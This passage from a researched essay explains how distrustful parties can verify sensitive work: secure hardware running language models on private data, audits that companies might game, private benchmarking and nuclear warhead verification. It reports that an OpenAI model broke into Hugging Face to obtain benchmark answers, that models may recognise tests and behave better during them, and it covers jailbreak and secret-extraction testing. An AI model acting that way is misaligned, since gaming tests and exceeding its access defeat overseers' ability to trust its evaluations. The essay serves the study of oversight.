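The second requirement is hard to meet because the hardware prevents outsiders from reading the program's memory but does not prevent the model from including a secret in its answer. When Duddu and He ran ordinary models in secure hardware, queries designed to extract secrets succeeded between 49% and 100% of the time. To prevent such leaks, they trained the model not to repeat listed secrets, even when they disturbed its internal calculations in the way most likely to cause a leak. A second model then checked each answer for hints and rewrote any that gave a secret away. The system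 also padded every answer to a fixed length, because the time a model takes to reply can reveal how much it found.

They tested Ministral, Gemma and OLMo, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. The scores are listed in that order and measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1.

| Task | Secure hardware only | With both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about one party's private document | 0.64, 0.81, 0.73 | 0.62, 0.80, 0.71 |
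| Name the categories that several private sets have in common | 0.68, 0.78, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.64, 0.69 |
| Answer questions from a private database | 0.64, 0.66, 0.69 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.67 |

With both defences, at most 5% of answers leaked a listed secret in any test. Accuracy on unrelated general questions fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

The leakage figures are probably too low, because the tests counted only leaks of secrets on a list made by a software tool, which looked for things like names, places, dates and phone numbers. The system did not protect anything the tool missed. The supplier's most sensitive facts, such as its profit margins, could easily be missing from the list unless the supplier added them itself. The averages also hide large differences between runs. On questions about a private document, the standard deviation of Ministral's score across five runs rose from 0.02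 to 0.15 with the defences on. That variation should matter more than the average to opponents who get only one run.

Attestation added little time. Fingerprinting a model took about a minute and had to be done only once, and signing the records added less than 0.2% to the running time. The leak check took much longer. Producing an answer took two or three seconds, but checking it took 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite took another 29. Checking a million answers one at a time would take about 100 days. A document review could skip this step, because the program can reject any answer other than "responsive" or "non-responsive".

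In the database task, an observer could also learn which records matter by watching which ones the system reads. Duddu and He prevented this by making the system read every record for every batch of questions, which they consider too slow for more than 100,000 records. A document review has to read every document anyway, so this protection would add no work.

### Bargaining inside the hardware

Secure hardware could also let the two sides use the supplier's secrets in writing the prompt without revealing them to the buyers. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, study a similar problem. An inventor must describe an idea to sell it, but an investor who has heard the idea no longer needs to pay. They propose that each side send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, where the inventor's agent reveals everything and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the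 program releases the invention and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes the conversation.

Suppose the invention is worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. Without protection, the inventor discloses nothing and there is no deal. Inside the hardware, the agents split the extra $600,000 equally, so the investor pays $700,000 and gains $300,000. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium if the hardware is secure enough and the agents serve their owners faithfully. If the agents make moderate errors, a cap on the investor's budget and a minimum price for the inventor preserve most of the benefit.

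In the price-fixing case, the buyers' agent could try different wordings on the supplier's real files, and only the final prompt would leave the machine. The supplier's agent could explain its lawyers' hints, such as the one about the trade fair, without the buyers' lawyers learning them. But the buyers' lawyers would have to accept a prompt without seeing the evidence for it, which is a lot to ask when they are professionally responsible for their client's case.

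Current agents may not behave as the theory assumes. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 simulated exchanges and scored how much each one disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt stated that the agent had no secure hardware and 0.45 when the prompt merely claimed that it did. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, because three of the ten models disclosed less. GPT-4o's disclosure fell by 71%. A failed attestation made all ten disclose less and cut the average to 0.09.

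The attestations in the experiment were simulated, and caution may have causes other than doubts about security. Still, an agent that becomes less cautious because its prompt contains a reassuring sentence should not decide when to reveal a client's secrets. Ordinary code can give the agent the secrets only after verifying the attestation.

### Flaws in the hardware

Someone who breaks the chip's protection may be able to read the supplier's documents or sign an attestation for a run that never took place. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported an attack that affected the latest secure hardware from Intel and AMD, as well as Nvidia's attestation. The attack required physical access to the machine, and Intel (2025) repeated that its products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this type. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to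 extract the secret behind attestation signatures on an earlier generation of AMD chips.

So neither the supplier nor the buyers should have the machine on their premises. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding "proof of cloud" to guard against physical access. The parties would then have to trust the data centre's staff not to tamper with the machine, but they wouldn't have to trust the staff to write the prompt or judge documents. Rival states would find even this difficult, since each may distrust the other's chips and data centres.

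Stephenson and colleagues also suggest splitting a secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief would need k of them to cooperate. If p is the chance of detecting each breach and C is the penalty for a provider that is caught, a secret is safe as long as its value is no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) ÷ (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a $1 million penalty and a 50% chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth $1 million, and three can protect a secret worth $21 million. But the formula assumes that each breach is detected independently. The October 2025 attack affected three manufacturers' products at once, so using different brands may add less safety than calculated.

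### Distrust of unexplained numbers

A shared system also needs random numbers, for example to seed the model or to sample rejected documents. If one side supplies a number without explaining how it was chosen, the other may suspect a trick for years.

In 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, the equations behind many of the digital signatures that secure the web. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that each curve came from putting a seed through a hash function, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had provided the seeds without explanation. Anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but the check didn't show why the NSA had chosen that seed. Similarly, a perfect attestation of a prompt doesn't show why its writers chose that wording.

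The suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. If the agency had known of a rare type of weak curve, it could have tried different seeds until one produced such a curve. The best-known innocent explanation for the seeds was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke about deserving a raise and later forgotten the exact words.

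In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. He calculated that even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options, while the attack people feared required about 2⁷⁰. It is still unclear why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that seem to have qualified.

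Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, but Valsorda writes that the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, also writes that this kind of doubt "chips away at trust". The NSA could have avoided much of the speculation by publishing its method along with the seeds.

Publishing the method would not be enough in a lawsuit, because 2³⁰ is still about a billion options, and a dishonest supplier needs far fewer. In the running example, a random sample of 2,401 rejected documents contains about 20 responsive ones, which gives the correct estimate of 80% recall. If the supplier chose the seed for the sample, it could secretly try 1,000 seeds and use its own software to identify the responsive documents. It would have about an 84% chance of finding a sample with eight or fewer, which would give an estimate of 91% or more, and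 it could still truthfully say that the seed was the time on its clock.

### Drawing a random number together

The remedy is for both sides to generate the number in a way that neither can steer:

1. The supplier and the buyers each secretly pick a long random number.
2. Each publishes the fingerprint of its number.
3. When both fingerprints are public, each side reveals its number, and the other checks it against the fingerprint.
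4. They add the two numbers, drop any digits beyond an agreed length, and use the result as the seed.

To see why this works, suppose each side picks a single digit and the supplier picks 7. If the buyers' digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so is the last digit of the sum. The same holds whatever the supplier picks, so each side can rely on the result as long as its own number was random. Without the fingerprints, the side that revealed its number second could choose one that gave the total it wanted.

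The side that reveals second can still work out the result before revealing, and refuse to continue if it dislikes that result. The protocol should penalize refusal, for example by letting the other side choose the sample. The draw must also come after the supplier has locked its collection and the program has fixed the numbered list of rejected documents. If the supplier knew the seed earlier, it could rearrange the documents so that the sample missed the damaging ones.

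The parties can use the same method to seed the model's random choices and to decide where to plant test documents. The draw doesn't need secure hardware, so it would stay fair even if someone found a flaw in the chip.

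## Audits in which the audited party helps set the test

Searching the supplier's emails does not change them, but an audit often tests something that is still running, such as a bank's loan software or an AI model. The company can make it behave differently while the auditor is watching. A company that helps design the test also learns what to prepare for.

### Fixed steps without an overall opinion

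Accountants already have a standard for checks whose steps the parties settle in advance. It is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, which applies to work agreed since January 2022. The accountant and the client agree on a list of procedures. The accountant then carries them out and reports each procedure with the findings.

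Suppose a foundation has given a charity €2 million to build clinics and wants to know where the money went. The foundation and the charity agree that an accountant will compare the charity's 50 largest invoices with its bank statements. The accountant might report that 48 matched, one payment was €3,000 too high and one invoice had no payment, but would not conclude whether the charity spent the grant properly. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars stresses that such work provides no assurance, in *The new agreed-upon procedure standard (ISRS 4400 (revised))*. According to the IAASB, regulators, funders and creditors ask for these reports to support or complement other information, such as audited accounts.

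This approach suits parties who distrust each other. They can agree on whether an invoice matches a payment even if they never agree on what "properly" means, and another accountant who repeated the steps should get the same result. But nobody vouches for the choice of steps. If the foundation had agreed to check only invoices above €10,000, a charity that had split a dubious €40,000 payment into five of €8,000 would get a clean report. The audited company may also be the only party that agrees the steps with the accountant, so a creditor who will rely on the report should ask to help choose them.

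An AI company and its critics could agree on a similar test, in which an auditor gives the model 1,000 dangerous requests and reports how many it refused, without judging whether the model is safe. But the company could train its model to refuse those 1,000 requests before the test, whereas last year's invoices already exist when the accountant chooses the steps.

### Passing in the laboratory and failing on the road

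Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. US regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Software in the cars detected the test from signs such as a steering wheel that did not turn, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars had the software when the scandal broke in 2015. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on roads.

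An AI company can practise the same kind of selective compliance. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study a platform that answers an auditor with one system and its customers with another. They note that auditors currently have to notify a platform before an audit, giving the platform time to prepare. They also cite two episodes at Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had given them for research, and critics of a later study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm found that the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Both episodes show how hard it is for outsiders to know which system they are studying, though neither proves that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

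A company can also train many models and submit the one that happens to score best. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) calls this "soft" manipulation, as opposed to "hard" manipulation, in which the company edits the model's parameters directly. What an auditor can detect depends on how much the company must disclose:

| What the auditor can examine | Edited parameters | A favourable model picked from many |
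|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Misses them | Misses it |
| Training data and code | Finds them | Usually misses it |
| Data and code, plus a plan registered beforehand | Finds them | Could find it |

Retraining from the disclosed code reproduces the chosen model, so it does not expose the selection. The table also rests on the assumption that severe penalties will deter companies from falsifying their records. The Cerebras protocol depends on the same kind of deterrence.

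### What makes an estimate manipulation-proof

Most of the theory concerns demographic parity, which compares a system's approval rates for two groups. A bank that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has a gap of 15 percentage points. An auditor can estimate the gap by running the bank's software on a random sample of applicants. But Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, point out that the bank can change its model after the audit. If the new model gives the same results for the applicants in the sample, repeating the test won't reveal the change.

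They therefore ask for more than an accurate estimate. An estimate is manipulation-proof to within ε if

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h that the bank could use and that answers the auditor's questions as the tested model did.

Here μ(h) is the true gap under model h, and μ̂ is the auditor's estimate.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women. The auditor asks about 100 of each, and the software approves 60 men and 60 women. The estimated gap is zero, which may well be correct at the time. The bank then installs a model that repeats those 200 answers, approves the other 400 men and refuses the other 400 women. It now approves 460 of the 500 men and 60 of the 500 women, a gap of 80 percentage points.

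The auditor can do much better if it knows that the bank's software uses a simple rule, such as one income cut-off for everybody. The auditor ranks the applicants by income and asks about one in the middle. The answer shows which half contains the cut-off, so the next question goes to the middle of that half, and so on. After ten questions the auditor knows all 1,000 decisions, and the bank cannot change any of them without changing one of its ten answers.

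Yan and Zhang's method extends this idea to other families of models. The auditor chooses each question to leave as few further questions as possible, even if the answer is the less helpful one. It stops when all the models that fit the answers have gaps within 2ε of one another, and reports the midpoint. Yan and Zhang proved that no method that avoids random choices needs fewer questions in the worst case. Finding the best question takes too much computation in practice, so they also designed a faster randomised version that needs somewhat more questions.

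### Why clever questions fail against flexible models

Companies rarely use anything as simple as an income cut-off. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if a company's models can fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats random sampling. An auditor then learns nothing about one applicant from the answer about another. For the same reason, the critical points protocol doesn't work for prompts.

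After such an audit, the distance between the lowest and highest possible gap is

2 − (share of the men asked about + share of the women asked about).

In the bank example, this is 2 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.6, so the true gap could be anything from 80 percentage points in favour of women to 80 in favour of men. To narrow that to 5 points either way, the auditor would have to ask about 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

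Godinot and colleagues also considered less flexible models. They imagined a "dictionary" that stores answers for a limited number of people and returns "no" for everyone else. When the dictionary could store answers for 500 of 1,000 people and the auditor asked 300 questions, even the best questions left a range of about 1, half the theoretical maximum.

They then tested four common types of model on records of students' exam results, criminal reoffending and incomes, with questions covering a tenth of each dataset. With the simplest models, the company had little room to manipulate the result on the two larger datasets. With models built from decision trees, it could manipulate the result across almost the whole range on the exam and income data, but much less on the reoffending data. All of these models are far smaller than a language model, which can fit much more complicated patterns.

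The theorem describes the worst a company could do, and a real bank would have reasons to stop well short of it. Refusing 400 women regardless of their finances would lose it good customers. The theorem also assumes that the auditor asks no new questions after the bank changes its model. If the auditor returned a month later and asked about 50 new men and 50 new women, the software would approve all the men and refuse all the women. Fresh random questions at unannounced times are therefore more useful than a single very clever test. Godinot and colleagues also conclude that regulators need more access than the ability to send questions.

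### Checking against answers the auditor already knows

Yan and Zhang assume that the tested model is a real one, but the platform in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' study can lie during the audit. It receives all the questions at once, recognises them as an audit, and changes just enough answers to look fair.

The auditor's defence is a set of cases for which it already knows the right answer, such as posts that a fair moderation system clearly should allow. The auditor checks whether the platform's answers are fair and whether they are accurate enough to come from a genuine model. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this defence fails if the platform knows what the auditor knows. Some possible model must pass both checks, because otherwise the auditor could condemn the platform without asking it anything. A platform that knows both checks can work out how such a model would answer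 and send those answers.

Keeping the cases secret helps, but not always enough. Suppose the bank really approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. To look fair, it falsely reports ten of the men's approvals as refusals and ten of the women's refusals as approvals. Its real model is wrong about 10% of the time, or in 20 of the 200 cases. If the model's error rate is the same for the 20 misreported cases, 18 right answers become wrong and two wrong ones become right, raising the total to 36 errors, or 18%. An auditor who can set the limit at 15% will catch the bank, but one who tolerates 20% because some honest banks have models that bad will pass it.

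Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, where platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the task was to recognise a smile, which good models all do about equally well, the gap that a platform could hide shrank towards zero as the number of questions grew. In the other three settings, platforms could still hide some of the gap even with thousands of questions.

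It is often simpler to test the system in normal use. The auditor can send some of the same questions through ordinary customers' accounts and compare the answers. If the bank's audit system changes 5% of answers, sending 100 questions through both channels has a better than 99% chance of exposing at least one difference. Language models often give different answers to the same question anyway, so the auditor would first have to measure that variation by repeating questions within each channel.

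### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

An auditor who sends questions to a company's servers reveals them to the company. The questions need to stay secret even when the company is honest, because the model may look for the answers itself. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark. The company will not want to hand over a copy of its model, but a determined auditor might reconstruct the model from enough of its answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tries to reduce that risk by limiting what the auditor learns to the fairness property being measured.

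Private benchmarking hides the test questions from the model's developer and the model from the tester. In 2024, Microsoft researchers built an early system for this, TRUCE, which could use either secure hardware or cryptography. They found that the hardware added negligible overhead, while the cryptography was slower but still usable.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses trusted execution environments and extends the check to customers. An audit of this kind has four stages:

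1. The developer and the auditor approve the program that will run and grade the test.
2. The developer sends in its model and the auditor sends in its questions, both encrypted.
3. The program releases the score, and the hardware attests which model and questions produced it.
4. When customers later use the service, they can check that it is running the model that passed.

The last stage is the most useful against selective compliance, because a company that swapped models after the audit could no longer show the right fingerprint. Secure hardware slows a model only slightly, and the larger burden is that the developer must also serve its customers from such hardware. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that everybody also has to trust the hardware's makers.

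The fingerprint must cover everything that shapes the answers, including the standing instructions and any filters around the model. Otherwise a company could weaken the filters without changing the fingerprint. Outside testers already struggle to examine the finished product. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

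Even a complete fingerprint of the software would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because its cars ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory. That software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. A language model might also recognise a test and behave better during it, even if nobody intended it to. The test questions therefore have to look like ordinary use, and an expert in the field needs to write them.

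### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, the rival developers OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their results that August. Relations between the companies were somewhat strained, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms.

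Each company used its own tests with few changes instead of writing a joint test, and their agreement mainly concerned access. All the models were already public, and OpenAI accessed Claude through the public interface (API) that paying developers use. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models because they would have interfered with the tests. This is a sensible way to find out how a model behaves by itself, but customers use the model with those safeguards on.

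OpenAI warned against reading its results as an exact comparison, and two examples show why. In one set of tests, OpenAI took conversations in which human testers had tried to talk particular models into breaking their standing instructions, and replayed them on other models. Claude did better than o3, which OpenAI had expected because the attacks targeted its own models' weaknesses. In a test of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

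The hallucination tests measure how often a model invents facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. A hospital might prefer the refusals, but so many of them might make a model useless to a student. Two companies that wanted a shared score would have to agree beforehand on how to count a refusal, just as the buyers and the supplier have to agree on doubtful documents.

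One test also showed a small sign of the Volkswagen problem. Sonnet 4 seemed to suspect that its instructions were role-play or an attempt to trick it. It didn't follow them or fall for the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer's instructions.

A rival's test is good at showing that a model *can* fail, because the rival has the skill and the motive to find faults. The models were public, so the other company could repeat a damaging conversation to check it. OpenAI found that Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, including some about whistleblowing, covered situations outside its own usual tests. Findings that embarrass the tester are more credible. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found OpenAI's general chat models, such as GPT-4.1, more open to misuse than the models that reason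 before answering.

Such a test cannot show how often a model fails in normal use, because the testers built the scenarios to be difficult. A good result is also weaker evidence than a bad one. Each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have encouraged restraint. The models were already on sale, so any dangerous flaw would have reached customers before testing began.

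The two companies later discussed a legally binding version, as The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), under the proposed terms each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

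### Secret questions and the right to contest them

A company that fails a secret test can fairly complain that the questions may be ambiguous, the official answers may be wrong, or the grader may have made mistakes, as OpenAI's did. It cannot identify specific errors if it never sees the questions. But if it sees them beforehand, the test may measure only how well it prepared.

The two sides can resolve most of this conflict by keeping the auditor's cases secret only until the company has answered. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' theorem is a reason for secrecy up to that point, but not afterwards. The two sides can still openly agree before the test on what it measures, which kinds of question it includes, how to grade the answers and what counts as a pass. The auditor then writes the questions and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that it cannot change them later. Once its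 answers are fixed, the company sees the questions it failed and can challenge them before a neutral expert.

Suppose the auditor draws 500 questions from a bank of 5,000, and the pass mark is 90%. The company gets 440 right, or 88%. It challenges 20 of the 60 it got wrong, and the expert throws out eight as unfair. The score becomes 440 out of 492, or 89.4%, which still fails. The auditor then retires the 60 questions that the company has seen. With private benchmarking, the other 440 stay secret, so the auditor can reuse them. Without private benchmarking, the company would have all 500 in its logs, and the bank would run out after ten audits.

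Appeals of this kind can only raise the score, because no company will challenge an answer that the grader wrongly marked as correct. The expert should therefore also check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

Letting the company write some of the questions is riskier. If it wrote half of them, it could score 100% on those and 70% on the auditor's, for an average of 85%. The company could instead suggest topics and sample questions and leave the final wording to the auditor. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, proposes that AI companies hand their internal tests to independent organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the results but not the questions. Each company would still know its own test, so its score on that test should not count.

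An audited party that can contest the test questions should not also control the report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms for outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. They could publish freely about tests they ran on the released model, but they needed the company's approval to publish work done under confidentiality agreements before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, negotiated better terms for its 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over what it wrote. A company could still withhold only the unflattering evidence, so the agreement should let the auditor state that the company withheld evidence and whether that evidence would have changed the conclusion.

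## Building a verification system that rival states both believe

No regulator can fine a state for cheating on an arms treaty, as one can fine a company for cheating in an audit, so the state's rival must be able to detect the cheating itself. Researchers have worked on an extreme case of this problem since the 1990s. One state, the host, presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a nuclear warhead due for dismantlement. Inspectors from the other state need to know that the warhead is real, since a host that dismantled dummies could keep its weapons. But the host won't let them look inside, because the design is secret.

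*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes two checks that any instrument for verifying warheads has to pass. In certification, the host makes sure that the instrument does not reveal secrets. In authentication, the inspectors make sure that it works as designed and that its readings are genuine.

Each check makes the other harder. The inspectors would learn most by taking the instrument apart after the measurement, but by then it may contain secret data, so the host will not give it back. Kütt and Glaser (2017) point out in *Vintage Verification* that the host is also the last to hold the instrument before the measurement, so it could tamper with it. They quote a Russian weapons expert who watched a demonstration at a US laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

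### The information barrier

Most of the proposed instruments rely on an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain, which has nuclear weapons, from helping Norway acquire them. The team therefore started with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, as a stand-in for plutonium, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*.

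*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the later version, which works on plutonium itself. Plutonium gives off a characteristic pattern of gamma rays, which the device uses to estimate the ratio of two forms of the metal, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The exact ratio in a warhead may be secret, so the device shows only whether the ratio exceeds a threshold both sides have agreed on.

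The partners built the electronics from ordinary commercial parts. To see which was easier to check, they wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions. In 2012 they tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present, and then improved its accuracy. It works in the laboratory, but they describe it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

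They also rehearsed inspections between two invented countries. Norway first played the nuclear-armed "Torland" and Britain the inspecting "Luvania", and they swapped roles in 2010, according to slides published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2016). That year the British hosts described a storage building ambiguously, so the Norwegian inspectors misunderstood its purpose and left with an incomplete picture of the site. Vague wording can do as much harm as loaded wording, even between allies who both want the inspection to succeed. The partners recommended that states define their terms and procedures before any visit.

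Norway and the United Kingdom also distinguish trust from confidence. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while confidence rests on evidence. Two friendly states may trust each other and still be unable to detect cheating. Rivals need a system that gives them confidence even when they don't trust each other.

### One unit to use, the rest to take apart

Joint design lets both states study the plans, but the inspectors still don't know whether a given unit matches them. Random selection can give them good evidence. Suppose the host delivers 20 supposedly identical units. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other 19 home to examine. If the host rigged one unit, there is a 5% chance that the inspectors use it for the measurement and so don't examine it. If the host rigged two or more, at least one will end up in the inspectors' laboratory.

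The host keeps the unit that measured the warhead, so the warhead's secrets are safe. Sandia National Laboratories (2015), a US weapons laboratory, reviewed a protocol that relies on selecting equipment at the last minute and concluded that this could be a valuable part of a verification system.

Random selection works only if the laboratory can recognise a rigged unit, which is hard if the rigging is a tiny change inside a chip. It also does not protect against a flaw in the shared design, because every unit has that flaw.

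### Deciding what counts as a warhead

A threshold is simple to agree on, but the host can work out from it exactly how much it can cheat without being caught. Suppose the device shows a green light for any object with at least 2 kilograms of plutonium. A host whose warheads each contain 4 kilograms could remove nearly half of it and still pass every inspection. Glaser and colleagues note that negotiators have nevertheless preferred this approach, partly because it can avoid having classified objects at the inspection.

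The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. This can reveal missing plutonium and distinguish one type of warhead from another. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports that the Pantex weapons plant in the United States has used such a system since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers. A later version from Sandia needs only 16 numbers per object.

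But every comparison depends on the template being authentic, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. If the host supplies a dummy as the template, every matching dummy will pass. To prevent this, the inspectors can choose a missile already on duty and use its warhead as the template. The host would then have to keep dummies on a large part of its active force to cheat. Someone also has to guard the template between inspections, which Sandia National Laboratories considered a significant extra burden.

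### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

An information barrier collects the secret data and then hides it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposes a method that never records the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags of 70 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers match without revealing them. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob opens nine pairs and confirms that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If those buckets already held 4,120 marbles each, Bob now counts 4,190 in both. He knows that the bags match, but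 he cannot work out the 70 because he never knew the starting number.

Suppose instead that the second bag holds only 60. Alice could hide the difference by putting ten extra marbles in one bucket of a pair, but this works only if Bob doesn't open that pair, and he has a 90% chance of opening it. If she has to repeat the proof with new buckets, her chance of fooling him both times is 1%.

In warhead inspections, bubbles take the place of the marbles. The host shines a beam of neutrons through the warhead onto detectors filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Dense parts of the warhead let fewer neutrons through, so the pattern of bubbles would reveal the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the exact opposite pattern. The following numbers are invented.

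| Detector | Secret preload | Added by a real warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,150 |
| Right | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |

With a real warhead, the inspectors see about 1,000 bubbles in every detector, the same count they would see with no warhead in the beam and no preload. With the fake, which has too little plutonium in the middle, the centre detector shows 150 more than that. Counts of this size normally vary by about √1,000, or 32, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance.

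The variation in the totals must not reveal anything either. If the host could preload exactly 900 and 600 bubbles, repeated totals would vary by about √100 = 10 at the centre and √400 = 20 on the left. The inspectors could then use this spread to work out how many neutrons had passed through each part. But the preload also comes from neutrons, so it varies at random too, and the spread in the totals is about 32 in every detector.

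A dishonest host could prepare a preload that suits the fake, with 750 at the centre instead of 900. To catch this, the inspectors test the template alongside the fake and randomly assign a set of detectors to each object. If the fake's preload ends up behind the template, the total at the centre is 750 + 100 = 850, which exposes the host. With one template and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round and a 3% chance of escaping it in all five. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

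Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, give a general limit. For n objects including the template, the host's chance of escaping one round is at most

1/n + β × (1 − 1/n),

where β is the chance that a mismatch passes because of random variation. With ten objects and β at 10%, this is 19%. The host does best if it fakes either one object or all nine. If it fakes five, it has to hope that the inspectors match all ten sets of detectors with the right kind of object, and there are 252 ways to choose five objects out of ten.

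A host that cheats also risks revealing its own secrets, because a failed comparison shows where the fake differs from the real warhead. An honest host that makes a mistake with the preload could leak information in the same way.

Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with cubes of aluminium and steel under a hood, using seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy. They could confirm a matching arrangement without learning its layout, and could detect arrangements that differed significantly. This is good evidence that the physics works, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a warhead in a military facility, where inspectors would also have to test several angles and energies and the host would be trying to deceive them.

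### What arms control never achieved

The United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both trusted for a device to verify warheads. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) reports that, despite many attempts, scientists had yet to produce a trusted device for this purpose. Kütt and Glaser responded by building a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The 6502 has about 4,200 transistors, few enough for experts to check every one, while an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has about 80 billion.

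States verified their nuclear treaties mostly by simpler means. They counted missiles, which are large and easy to recognise, and did not inspect the warheads' contents. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of three types of agreement: limits on US and Soviet or Russian weapons, bans on nuclear tests, and promises by other states not to acquire the bomb. The strongest verification system for each type had no known major failure, though weaker earlier ones did fail. Inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon.

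Baker is cautiously hopeful about verification for AI because all the strongest verification systems grew out of weaker ones. States could start with limited checks and extend them when they become more worried. But states have been less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons, and it is harder to recognise what a chip is computing than to recognise a missile.

### An AI system as the inspector

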